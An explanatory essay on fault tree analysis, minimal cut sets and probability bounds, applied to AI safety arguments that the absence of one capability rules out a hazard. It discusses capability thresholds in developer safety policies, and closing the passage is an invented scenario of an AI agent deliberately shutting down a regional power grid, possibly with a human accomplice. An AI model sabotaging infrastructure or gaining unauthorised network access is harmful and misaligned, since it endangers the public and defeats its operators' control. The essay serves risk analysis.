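# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and the claim that limiting one AI capability rules out a hazard

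## What a fault tree is and why AI safety arguments resemble one

Engineers use fault tree analysis to work out how an accident could happen. The analyst writes down the accident, then what would cause it, then what would cause each of those causes, and stops at events that need no further breaking down. The resulting diagram uses "and" and "or" to show which smaller failures would cause the accident, together or alone. Engineers have drawn fault trees for missiles, nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and a few researchers now draw them for AI.

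A common argument about AI has the same structure: a hazard needs A, B and C; this AI system lacks C; so it cannot cause the hazard. Suppose that an attack with a biological weapon takes someone who wants to carry it out, the right materials, and the knowledge to turn them into a weapon. According to this argument, if the attacker lacks the knowledge and the model cannot supply it, the model's other abilities hardly matter. In a weaker version, C is unlikely rather than absent, so the hazard can be no more probable than C. Either version is a *single-capability bound*, a claim that a hazard is ruled out, or its probability capped, because one capability it needs is absent or unlikely.

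In fault tree terms, if the hazard is the output of an AND gate and C is one of the inputs, the hazard can't occur without C. Whether the hazard has that structure is an empirical question, and the argument itself is not evidence that it does.

### Gates and basic events

*Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of lecture slides on reliability (Rausand, 2005), gives the example of a building's fire pumps. Two pumps share one engine and deliver water through one valve. The *top event*, the unwanted outcome that the tree analyses, is that no water comes out. This happens if the valve sticks or if both pumps fail to deliver water. Each pump fails to deliver water if it breaks down or if the engine stops. The analysis stops there, so the stuck valve, the two pump breakdowns and the engine failure are the *basic events*, the events at the bottom of the tree.

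An *OR gate* is a link whose output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs. An *AND gate* is a link whose output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and Rausand adds that they must occur at the same time. If pump 1 breaks in March and a mechanic repairs it before pump 2 breaks in June, the building has water throughout. With V for the valve, E for the engine and P1 and P2 for the pumps, the whole tree fits on a line:

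no water = V OR [(P1 OR E) AND (P2 OR E)]

The engine appears twice in the tree, which makes the second pump a weaker backup. To see how much weaker, an analyst works out the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that together produce the top event.

*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) formally defines a fault tree as a rooted directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, with a single point at the top and no loops. Each point is labeled AND, OR or basic event, and the basic events are exactly the points with nothing beneath them. A basic event has the value 1 if it has occurred and 0 if it has not. An AND gate takes the smallest value among its inputs, an OR gate takes the largest, and the top event occurs if the root's value is 1. Because one basic event can feed several gates, as the engine does, a fault tree need not be a tree in the mathematical sense.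 This basic version cannot express that an event has partly occurred or that one event must come before another. Rausand concedes that the method does not fully suit scenarios that change over time, and that it may miss some problems altogether because it allows only two values.

The two gates also represent different relationships between inputs and output. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, explains that the inputs to an AND gate jointly cause the output, while the inputs to an OR gate only restate it more specifically. For example, "pump 1 has broken down" is one way for pump 1 to give no water, whereas the loss of both pumps together causes the loss of supply. Checking an OR gate therefore means asking whether its list of cases is complete, while checking an AND gate means asking whether the outcome could still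 occur with one input missing. Anyone who maintains that a hazard needs A, B and C is making a causal claim, and should address whether the hazard could still occur with one of them missing.

Engineers also define the top event strictly. Rausand wants it to specify what, where and when, such as a fire in the process oxidation reactor during normal operation. "AI causes a catastrophe" would not meet this standard. Vesely and colleagues are just as careful about the system's boundary, which they illustrate with a telephone. If the bell is too quiet to hear from the far end of the house, the analyst can draw the boundary close to the telephone, but static on the line requires a much wider one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary around the AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than around the model alone. This choice can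 determine the outcome of an argument, because a model may lack an ability on its own but have it when connected to the right software.

### From missiles to reactors to the moon

According to Rausand, Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962 to study the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Boeing then improved the method. The nuclear industry took it up later, on a far larger scale, though Jackson and colleagues say the method originated there. The landmark nuclear application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government estimate of the probability of catastrophic reactor accidents. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale application of fault trees together with event trees, which work in the opposite direction, from one initiating event forward through what might follow.

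The study was controversial, but the group that reviewed it recommended that the Commission use the method more widely, which led to the 1981 handbook. Vesely and colleagues wrote the handbook partly as the text for a course that more than 200 of the Commission's staff and contractors had taken since 1975, and partly to record knowledge about building fault trees that nobody had documented elsewhere. Vesely was also lead author of NASA's version two decades later, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which covers human error and failures that share a cause at greater length.

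According to the foreword to NASA's handbook, someone asked early in the Apollo programme how likely astronauts were to reach the moon and return safely. A calculation "of some sort" gave an unacceptably low chance of success. The result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Until then, it relied on qualitative methods, chiefly failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if each part of a system failed.

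The number that managers disliked may well have been bad. Stamatelatos and colleagues give neither the figure nor the method behind it, and Apollo brought home every crew it sent towards the moon, which casts doubt on a very low estimate. The larger loss was probably the habit of asking about combinations of failures. An analysis that takes failures one at a time can miss an accident that needs two of them, and the 2002 handbook has a section explaining why such analyses cannot simply be added together to make a fault tree. Its foreword also warns that several probable and nearly harmless events, occurring together, are often a greater threat to safety than a single rare disaster. In a fault tree, such a combination is an AND gate that offers very little protection because all its inputs are likely.

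### Thresholds and if-then commitments

AI companies' safety policies contain the same kind of reasoning in prose. It usually begins with a *threat model*, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for cases with an adversary who intends harm, such as a terrorist or a cyber criminal. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it in its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for any specific way in which a model might pose a threat. The wider sense is more useful here because it also covers an AI system that does damage nobody asked for.

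A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. An *inability claim* is a claim, backed by tests or argument, that an AI system cannot do some stated thing. Developers make such claims to show that a model is still below a threshold. The *if-then commitment* connects the two. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes it as a developer's promise that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay development or deployment if necessary. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help from it.

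This promise contains an AND gate. The harm requires both a model with the capability and a gap in the safeguards, and the developer undertakes never to let both hold at once. As long as the capability is missing, the safeguards can be missing too. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing standard if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The safety argument for such a model depends mostly on the claim that it lacks the capability.

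Karnofsky's proposal for testing inability puts a second AND gate below the first. The most direct evidence would come from what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, a test about as hard as the feared task. The model would guide an amateur through a harmless project as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Because such tests are slow and expensive, developers can instead test a skill that the hard task requires and treat failure as evidence that the model would fail the whole task. A model that passes the skill test may still be unable to do the whole task. Even success on the limit eval would leave open what the model can do outside a controlled setting, though Karnofsky thinks developers should by then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

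*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

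It has become harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026 and reported that thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Earlier that month, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. The review did not settle how large the risk is.

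In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework that contains this threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

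Some safety arguments still rely on missing capabilities, however. Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers argue that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and it allows that this argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns AI that can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier". This wording implies an AND gate for which well-resourced attackers already have most of the inputs but lack one.

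### Fault trees in work on AI risk

Explicit fault trees for AI are older than any of these policies. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites work from 2017 in which Barrett and Baum applied the method to a scenario where a superintelligent system takes over. Koessler and Schuett left fault trees off their list of ten techniques for AI companies because they thought that fault trees and event trees alone might be too simplistic, since an AI catastrophe would involve interacting economic, political and social factors as well as component failures. This is a strong objection to a diagram with five boxes. But their list still includes fault trees indirectly, because one of the ten techniques is bow-tie analysis, which Touzet and colleagues describe as a fault tree of causes joined to an event tree of consequences.

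Two papers from December 2025 support using fault tree analysis in AI risk assessment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes it among its techniques for building scenarios and treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk. Touzet and colleagues make the same point in criticizing companies for mostly measuring capabilities, which are only inputs to a risk estimate. In a fault tree, a capability belongs near the bottom, so a test score doesn't measure the risk of the top event until someone has specified the gates between them.

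Touzet and colleagues also sketch what such a tree might look like. The top event is a disinformation campaign, run with AI, that destabilises a democratic election. The branches, in shortened form, are: AI generates convincing fake media AND human oversight fails to detect the fakes OR AI-driven targeting delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify it. The sketch has no brackets, and whether limiting one capability rules out the top event depends on where they go. If the sketch means "fake media AND (undetected OR targeted OR amplified)", a model that cannot generate fake media could not produce the top event. If it means "(fake media AND undetected) OR targeted OR amplified", targeting alone could produce the top event, perhaps with material that people wrote, so the missing ability rules out nothing. The sketch is only an illustration in a table,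 and Touzet and colleagues do not rest a safety claim on it.

Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which formalism suits which class of AI risk. They list event trees, chain event graphs, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as alternatives to fault trees. Part of their doubt concerns the engineering tradition, which assumes that analysts can broadly identify a system's failure modes in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a pump but questionable for a general-purpose AI system deployed in the world. They compare two current proposals in detail. One breaks representative scenarios into steps and estimates each step. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, so that the chance of a later stage can depend on how an earlier one went. Jackson and colleagues warn that if separate groups model the same scenario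 with different formalisms, their outputs will be hard to compare.

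## How minimal cut sets are derived

The formula for Rausand's fire pumps, V OR [(P1 OR E) AND (P2 OR E)], has a shorter equivalent:

no water = V OR E OR (P1 AND P2)

The two expressions are true in the same circumstances, but the shorter one makes it obvious that engine failure alone stops the water. Its three terms correspond to the tree's minimal cut sets, {V}, {E} and {P1, P2}.

*CutSets for ETA and FTA*, a set of lecture notes on fault trees and event trees, defines a *cut set* as any group of basic events that is enough to bring about the top event when they all happen together. It is a *minimal cut set* if taking away any one event would leave a group that is no longer enough. The set {E, P1} is a cut set, since there is no water when the engine and pump 1 have both failed, but it isn't minimal, because the engine failure alone is enough. The set {P1, P2} is minimal, because either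 pump can supply the building without the other.

Vesely and colleagues write that if one of the failures in a minimal cut set does not occur, the top event will not occur "(by this combination)". A mechanic who repairs pump 1 in time prevents the combination {P1, P2} but does nothing about the valve or the engine. Similarly, someone who argues that a hazard needs A, B and C, and that C is missing, has usually described one cut set and shown only that the hazard won't come about by that combination. To rule out the hazard entirely, they would need the complete list of minimal cut sets, which analysts usually derive using algebra.

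### Reducing a tree by algebra

Engineers write OR as + and AND as ·, so that a fault tree becomes an equation. Most of the simplification uses three laws. The distributive law, X·(Y + Z) = X·Y + X·Z, multiplies out brackets as in school algebra. The idempotent law, which has no counterpart in school algebra, is X·X = X and X + X = X. It holds because repeating an event adds nothing. The law of absorption is X + X·Y = X. If X alone is enough to cause the accident, then X together with Y is not a new way for it to happen.

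Vesely and colleagues apply these laws to a small pumping system, in which two pumps and one valve stand between an inexhaustible source of water and a reactor. The top event T is that no water reaches the reactor. A is the failure of pump 1 to run, B is the same failure in pump 2, and C is the valve failing closed. The analysis ignores the pipes. They start from a tree that is more complicated than it needs to be, with four intermediate events, E1 to E4:

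T = E1·E2

E1 = A + E3

E3 = B + C

E2 = C + E4

E4 = A·B

The analyst can start at the bottom and substitute upwards. Putting E3 into E1 gives E1 = A + B + C, and putting E4 into E2 gives E2 = C + A·B. The top event is therefore

T = (A + B + C)·(C + A·B)

The distributive law turns this into six terms:

T = A·C + A·A·B + B·C + B·A·B + C·C + C·A·B

The idempotent law shortens A·A·B and B·A·B to A·B, shortens C·C to C, and allows the analyst to drop the duplicate A·B:

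T = A·C + A·B + B·C + C + A·B·C

C now stands alone as a term, so by the law of absorption A·C, B·C and A·B·C are redundant:

T = C + A·B

The minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}, so the reactor goes without water if either the valve fails closed or both pumps fail. Checking the eight possible combinations of the three events confirms this. The reactor goes without water in five of them, the four that include C and the one in which both pumps fail while the valve is open. Vesely and colleagues admit that anyone could have seen this from a drawing of the system. The method is useful for systems whose minimal cut sets nobody could find that way.

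A fault tree has many equivalent forms but only one list of minimal cut sets, so the shape of the diagram is weak evidence about what an accident requires. The pumping tree has an AND gate at the top, but the stuck valve (C) is enough to cause the top event because C sits under both E1 and E2. In a later chapter, Vesely and colleagues advise designers to put AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible, to eliminate single events that bring down the whole system. This works only if no event by itself satisfies every branch of the gate. The same condition applies to a prose argument that lists several requirements for a disaster, because such a list is an AND gate at the top of a tree that nobody has reduced to its minimal cut sets.

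### Path sets

The same algebra can answer the opposite question, what would guarantee that the accident does not happen. A *path set* is a set of basic events whose non-occurrence ensures that the top event does not occur, and a *minimal path set* is a smallest such set. To find them, the analyst takes the negation of the equation, writing X′ for "X does not occur", and applies De Morgan's laws:

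(X + Y)′ = X′·Y′

(X·Y)′ = X′ + Y′

In words, preventing the output of an OR gate means preventing every input, while for an AND gate preventing one input is enough. For the pumping system:

T′ = (C + A·B)′

T′ = C′·(A·B)′

T′ = C′·(A′ + B′)

T′ = C′·A′ + C′·B′

The minimal path sets are {C, A} and {C, B}. The reactor gets its water if the valve is open and either pump 1 or pump 2 is running. An analyst can also find these sets by negating every event in the tree, swapping the AND and OR gates, and then finding the minimal cut sets of the new tree.

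Vesely and colleagues remark that analysts often skip path sets. For an argument about safety, path sets are more useful than cut sets, because guaranteeing safety means preventing every event in at least one path set. The fire pumps' path sets are {V, E, P1} and {V, E, P2}, so the building is guaranteed water only if all three events in one of these sets are prevented. A single-capability bound is the claim that one event forms a path set by itself. Neither the fire pumps nor the reactor's pumping system has such an event.

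### The pressure tank

The best-known worked example in Vesely and colleagues is a tank that a motor-driven pump fills from a reservoir, taking 60 seconds to reach full pressure. An operator presses a switch, S1, which closes a relay, K1. K1 stays closed and powers a second relay, K2, which runs the pump. When the tank reaches full pressure, a pressure switch, S, opens and cuts power to K2, and the pump stops. As a backup in case the pressure switch sticks, a timer relay, R, opens after 60 seconds of continuous power and releases K1, which also cuts power to K2.

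The top event is that the tank ruptures after pumping starts. The analysis leaves out plumbing and wiring faults, and it assumes that the tank always bursts if the pump runs past 60 seconds. The tank can also burst through a defect of its own. The reduced tree is:

rupture = tank + K2 + S·(S1 + K1 + R)

Here each symbol stands for the failure of that component. The bracket holds the three failures that would defeat the timer. Multiplying out gives five minimal cut sets, two with one event and three with two:

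| Minimal cut set | What has failed | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {K2} | the relay that runs the pump | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| {tank} | the tank itself | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% |
| {S, R} | pressure switch and timer relay | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | under 0.1% |
| {S, K1} | pressure switch and relay K1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |
| {S, S1} | pressure switch and starting switch | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |

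The probabilities are calculated from the failure probabilities of the individual components: 10⁻⁴ for the pressure switch and for the timer relay, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for each of K1, K2 and S1, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the tank. The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set, which is correct only if the failures are independent, and then adds the results across cut sets. This addition, called the *rare-event approximation*, ignores the chance that two cut sets occur together, so it overestimates the total, but only very slightly when every probability is this small.

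The five figures add up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Vesely and colleagues print 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, which looks like a slip, since the shares they give (86% for K2 and 14% for the tank) match only the first total.

K2 contributes most of the total probability because the pressure switch and the timer both work by cutting power to K2's coil, so neither can stop the pump if K2's contacts have stuck together. Vesely and colleagues suggest replacing K2 with a pair of relays. If the pump then kept running only when both relays stuck, and if they failed independently, the relays' contribution would fall from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the total would fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, a seventh of what it was.

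The pressure switch belongs to three of the five cut sets, more than any other component, and its whole job is to prevent overfilling. Replacing it with one that could never fail would eliminate those three cut sets but reduce the probability of rupture by less than 0.1 percent. The plausible claim that "the tank cannot overfill unless the pressure switch fails" is true only of those three cut sets, which together contribute very little to the risk.

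Engineers also have to think beyond the cut sets. Vesely and colleagues think the worst flaw in this design is that it monitors the controls instead of the pressure. They would put a relief valve on the tank and remove the timer. They arrived at these changes, which appear nowhere in the table, by looking at the list of cut sets and then asking what the system was for.

### How computers handle large trees

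The five cut sets depend on how finely the analyst divides the events. Vesely and colleagues give a fuller tree for the same tank that includes failures caused by conditions outside a component's design and some faults from outside the system. That tree has 5 single-event cut sets and 24 two-event cut sets. The 24 come from one AND gate with eight causes on one side and three on the other, since any of the eight can combine with any of the three.

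This multiplication makes large trees hard to analyze. An AND gate over ten OR gates, each with four separate basic events, has 4¹⁰ minimal cut sets, which is more than a million from only 40 basic events. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had over 64 million. They also say that the number of events and gates is a very poor guide to the number of cut sets, so an analyst may not know beforehand whether a tree is manageable.

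The earliest program for finding minimal cut sets, PREP, dates from 1970. One of its two methods was to fail every event singly, then every pair, then every group of three, and see which combinations produced the top event. PREP accepted up to 2,000 components, which form about 1.3 billion groups of three. A year later, ELRAFT gave each basic event its own prime number and represented a cut set by the product of its events' primes. If A is 2, B is 3 and C is 5, then {A, B, C} is 30. If {C} is also a cut set, {A, B, C} is redundant, because 5 divides 30. For large trees, the products soon became too big for the computer to store.

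The method that lasted is MOCUS ("method of obtaining cut sets"). *Qualitative Analysis*, a page in the software company PTC's manual, credits it to Fussell and Vesely in 1972. MOCUS starts with a one-row table containing the top event and repeatedly replaces gates with their inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go in the same row, because they all have to occur together, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row.

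Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, works through an industrial safety system that is supposed to detect a hazard and contain it. It has two detection channels and two valves, and it fails if both channels fail or if both valves fail. Channel 1 fails if sensor 1, sensor 2 or a logic unit fails. Channel 2 fails if sensor 3 or a relay fails. With some of Jahanian's steps combined, the table develops like this:

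| Step | Rows |
|---|---|
| 1 | {both channels}; {both valves} |
| 2 | {channel 1, channel 2}; {valve 1, valve 2} |
| 3 | {sensor 1, channel 2}; {sensor 2, channel 2}; {logic unit, channel 2}; {valve 1, valve 2} |
| 4 | {sensor 1, sensor 3}; {sensor 1, relay}; {sensor 2, sensor 3}; {sensor 2, relay}; {logic unit, sensor 3}; {logic unit, relay}; {valve 1, valve 2} |

No gates remain after step 4, so the seven rows are cut sets. They are all minimal because no basic event appears twice in the tree. When an event does appear more than once, some rows contain others, and PTC's *MOCUS* describes a final pass that removes the larger ones. In the pumping system, that pass would remove {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, the same sets we removed by hand using absorption. Six of Jahanian's seven cut sets concern detection, but the seventh, the pair of valves, accounts for about 95% of the probability of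 failure.

A *binary decision diagram* avoids the list altogether. *Reliability analysis based on binary decision diagrams* describes it as a way of representing a Boolean function by two-way branching. The analyst, or the program, asks about one event at a time. For the pumping system, the diagram asks first whether the valve has failed closed. If so, there is no water. If not, it asks whether pump 1 has failed, and only if it has does it ask about pump 2. Every route through the diagram excludes every other, so their probabilities can simply be added, with no approximation:

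P(T) = P(C) + [1 − P(C)]·P(A)·P(B)

If all three failures are independent and have probability 0.1, this gives 0.109, while the sum over cut sets gives 0.11.

That difference is trivial, but the error can be much larger. In *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA is probabilistic safety assessment), Epstein and Rauzy take a system that fails when any three of its six components fail, where each component fails with probability 0.1. It has 20 minimal cut sets, and the rare-event sum is 0.02. The exact answer is 0.01585, so the sum is about 26% too high. Vesely and colleagues had said that the sum is generally within 10% of the true value when the result is below 0.1, as it is here. If each component fails half the time, the method breaks down, because the 20 cut sets sum to 2.5 and a probability can't exceed 1. The true value is about 0.66. Engineers designed the shortcut for relays that fail once in tens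 of thousands of trials. A tree whose events are as likely as not requires the exact calculation.

Stamatelatos and colleagues list decision diagrams among the additions that NASA's 2002 handbook made to the 1981 text. Remenyte and Andrews, in *Qualitative analysis of complex modularized fault trees using binary decision diagrams*, recommend them because the older methods have to approximate on complex systems and lose accuracy. Decision diagrams can take a lot of memory, because their size depends on the order of the questions and a bad order can make them grow exponentially too. The largest nuclear models could not be analysed with decision diagrams until Epstein and Rauzy found suitable ways to rewrite the formulas.

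### What the programs discard

Most programs that list cut sets discard some as they go to keep the list short, which engineers call *truncation*. They may drop sets with more than a certain number of events, or sets whose probability falls below a cutoff. The Reactor Safety Study kept only cut sets of one or two events for its calculations of independent failures. It examined larger sets only for causes that could trigger all their events together.

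If independent events each have a probability of about 10⁻³, a cut set of two events has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and a cut set of three about 10⁻⁹, so analysts can limit the size of cut sets and leave out those with three events. This works only if the events are rare. Three independent events with a probability of one half each occur together one time in eight, so that cut set is more likely than a single event with a probability of 0.1.

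Some programs also remove improbable basic events before they solve the tree. *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual* (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993) documents software that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had developed for reactor studies. If the analyst sets a probability cutoff, the program marks any basic event below it FALSE. An AND gate with a FALSE input becomes FALSE, while an OR gate loses that input. The arithmetic is sound for a single cut set, because a combination of events can't be more probable than its least probable member, whether or not the events are independent. But if FALSE spreads to the top of the tree, the program displays the message "The TOP event cannot occur (FALSE)!" An analyst who had only entered a very low probability could therefore be told that the accident is impossible. The two versions of the single-capability bound differ in the same way, since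 one treats C as unlikely and the other treats it as absent.

Truncation also errs in the dangerous direction, because discarding cut sets understates the risk, whereas the rare-event sum overstates it. Vesely and colleagues warn that with such methods it is impossible to determine how much probability has been discarded. Epstein and Rauzy give the example of a program that keeps a thousand cut sets of probability 10⁻⁹ each and ignores a million of probability 10⁻¹¹ each. The ones it keeps total 10⁻⁶ and the ones it ignores total 10⁻⁵, so the reported risk is too low by a factor of about ten. They say that most practitioners largely ignore this problem. They also compared the usual method with exact results on all 181 accident sequences of a large nuclear model, and found that it gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. As they point out, one model is not much evidence about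 the rest of the industry, but this was among the first times anyone could check the method against exact results.

The error in the total is not the only problem for an argument that relies on blocking one event. Suppose that in Epstein and Rauzy's example all of the thousand surviving cut sets contain some event X, and none of the million discarded ones do. A reader of the printed list could then conclude that there is no accident without X, although blocking X would remove only about 9% of the risk. The output would not reveal the mistake, because the program has deleted the cut sets that show how the accident happens without X.

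The problem could be worse when the harm is deliberate. Blocking one way to burst the tank doesn't make a worn relay more likely to fail, but an attacker who finds one route closed may well try another. A cut set can have a low probability only because attackers have an easier option. If blocking X removes that option, the probability used to discard the cut set is no longer valid.

The remedy takes fairly little work. According to Russell and colleagues, an analyst using SAPHIRE can set any event to FALSE by hand. Setting X to FALSE and solving the tree again with a much lower cutoff, or none, lists the combinations that can still produce the top event when X cannot occur. The remaining tree is usually smaller than the original, so the computer can often keep far more of its cut sets.

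## When blocking one event blocks the top event

An event that belongs to every minimal cut set is a *necessary event*. If an analyst sets it to FALSE and solves the tree again, no cut sets are left. Someone who uses a single-capability bound to rule out a hazard therefore claims both that the capability is a necessary event for the hazard and that the AI system lacks it or probably lacks it.

### The theorem

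The result holds for a *monotone tree*, in which adding basic events can never prevent the top event. Engineers call such a tree "coherent". Every tree built only from AND and OR gates is monotone, because switching on another input can turn either gate's output on but never off.

Let T be the top event of a monotone tree, and suppose that T can occur. For any basic event E, the following statements are either all true or all false:

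- T cannot occur without E, so blocking E blocks T.
- E belongs to every minimal cut set.
- {E} is a minimal path set.
- T = E·R, where R is some combination of the other events.

To prove this, suppose that E belongs to every minimal cut set but T has occurred without E. The basic events that occurred form a cut set, because they produced T and, since the tree is monotone, would have produced it even if other events had also occurred. Removing events one at a time, for as long as the rest still form a cut set, leaves a minimal cut set. This set lacks E because E did not occur, and that contradicts the assumption that every minimal cut set contains E. Conversely, suppose that some minimal cut set lacks E. If its events occur and no other basic events do, T occurs without E.

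The statement about path sets restates the first statement, since {E} is a path set if T cannot occur without E. This path set is minimal because its only smaller subset is the empty set, which would be a path set only if T could never occur. For the last statement, we write T as the sum of its minimal cut sets. If they all contain E, the distributive law gives T = E·R, where R is the sum of the cut sets with E factored out. Conversely, if T = E·R, then T is 0 whenever E is 0.

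A single-capability bound is therefore much easier to refute than to establish, because finding one minimal cut set without E refutes it, while establishing it requires knowing that no such set exists.

The reactor's pumping system, where T = C + A·B, has no necessary event, because its cut sets {C} and {A, B} share no event. In general, if one event is enough to cause the accident, no other event can be necessary, because a necessary event must belong to every cut set, including the one that contains only the first event. The pressure tank has two single-event cut sets, so it has no necessary event either. The safety system that Jahanian analyses has no single-event cut sets, but it also has no necessary event, because two of its cut sets, {sensor 1, sensor 3} and {valve 1, valve 2}, share no event.

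*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, by Andrews and Lunt, includes a teaching example of a tree with a necessary event. Its minimal cut sets are {B, D} and {A, B, C}. Both contain B, so blocking B blocks the top event T. This is harder to see if the tree is drawn from that list, because the top gate is an OR gate and B appears in two separate branches. Factoring the expression for T gives T = B·D + A·B·C = B·(D + A·C), which shows that T cannot occur without B.

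Fault trees have a symbol for a necessary condition, the INHIBIT gate. Vesely and colleagues draw it as a hexagon with one input below and a condition in an ellipse at the side. The output occurs only if the input occurs while the condition holds, so the gate is logically an AND gate. In one of their examples, a chemical reaction goes to completion only if a catalyst is present. In a variant of the symbol, the input is necessary but not always sufficient, and the ellipse gives the fraction of cases in which the output follows.

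The symbol marks what is necessary for the output of one gate, which may be far below the top event. In the pressure tank's tree, an INHIBIT gate connects more than 60 seconds of pumping to a rupture. Overpumping is necessary for that kind of rupture, but not for one caused by a defect in the tank. Claims about AI hazards can also mistake a requirement of one branch for a requirement of the top event. For example, an attacker may need expert knowledge in the branch that the writer had in mind, but not to cause the hazard in some other way.

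### An upper limit without independence

Developers can seldom be certain that a capability is absent, so they often need the weaker version of the argument, in which E is merely unlikely. If E is a necessary event, every case in which T occurs is also a case in which E occurs. Therefore

P(T) ≤ P(E)

P(T) cannot exceed P(E), no matter how the events depend on each other, because P(T) = P(E)·P(R given E) and P(R given E) is at most 1.

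Jahanian factors out the events common to all the minimal cut sets and multiplies probabilities to get P(T) = P(E)·P(R), which is correct only if E and R are independent. Vesely and colleagues warn that an AND gate's output may be significantly more probable than the product of its inputs' probabilities. In the extreme case, where the second input occurs whenever the first does, the output is as probable as the first input.

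The bound is a case of the Fréchet inequalities, published in 1935. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, give them for two events as

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A·B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If A has probability 0.3 and B has probability 0.2, the probability of both is between 0 and 0.2. If A and B are independent, it is 0.06.

The gap between the product of the probabilities and the Fréchet upper bound widens as the list of requirements grows. Ten steps with a probability of one half each all succeed about once in a thousand tries if they are independent, but without independence they could all succeed as often as half the time. Multiplying lets an analyst make a hazard look as improbable as they like by dividing it into more steps, whereas the Fréchet bound is low only if at least one step is improbable.

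Fault tree analysts usually assume that basic events are independent. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) justifies this by arguing that any dependence between basic events comes from a common cause, which the analyst should add to the tree. That is good advice for an analyst who knows the common causes. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) covers cases where nobody can defend a particular model of the dependence. Its method treats the probability of each combination of inputs as unknown, requires only that these probabilities add up to the known probability of each input, and finds the highest and lowest results consistent with that.

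If E is not a necessary event, P(E) alone is no longer a valid limit, but a simple correction repairs it. T can occur only together with E or through one of the cut sets that lack E, so

P(T) ≤ P(E) + the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that lack E

A cut set with several events is at most as probable as its least likely event, so that event's probability can replace the set's in the sum, again without assuming anything about dependence. If E is certain not to occur, the first term is zero and the sum is an upper bound on the remaining risk.

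Miralles-Dolz and colleagues recalculated the pressure tank's probability of rupture, using a range of probabilities for each component. Assuming independence, they found it was between 2.95 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.05 × 10⁻⁵. Without any assumption about dependence, the upper end was 1.905 × 10⁻⁴, nearly five times as high.

The corrected bound reproduces that figure. At the top of its range, the pressure switch fails with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The cut sets without the switch are {K2}, at 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and {tank}, at 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The three probabilities add up to 1.905 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly 80% of this worst case comes from the pressure switch, which accounted for less than 0.1% of the risk when the failures were independent. The earlier conclusion that a perfect pressure switch would hardly help therefore depended on the failures being independent.

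### An invented example

Suppose that an AI agent works for a company that runs a regional electricity grid. The top event is that the agent deliberately shuts the grid down within a year of its deployment. The scenario and all of its numbers are invented:

- G: the agent can plan a long operation (probability 0.2).
- N: it can break into the control network by itself (0.1).
- U: a human accomplice gives it access (0.3).
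- E: it can carry out the shutdown once it has access (0.05).

The agent needs a plan, a way in and the ability to finish the job, so

T = G·(N + U)·E

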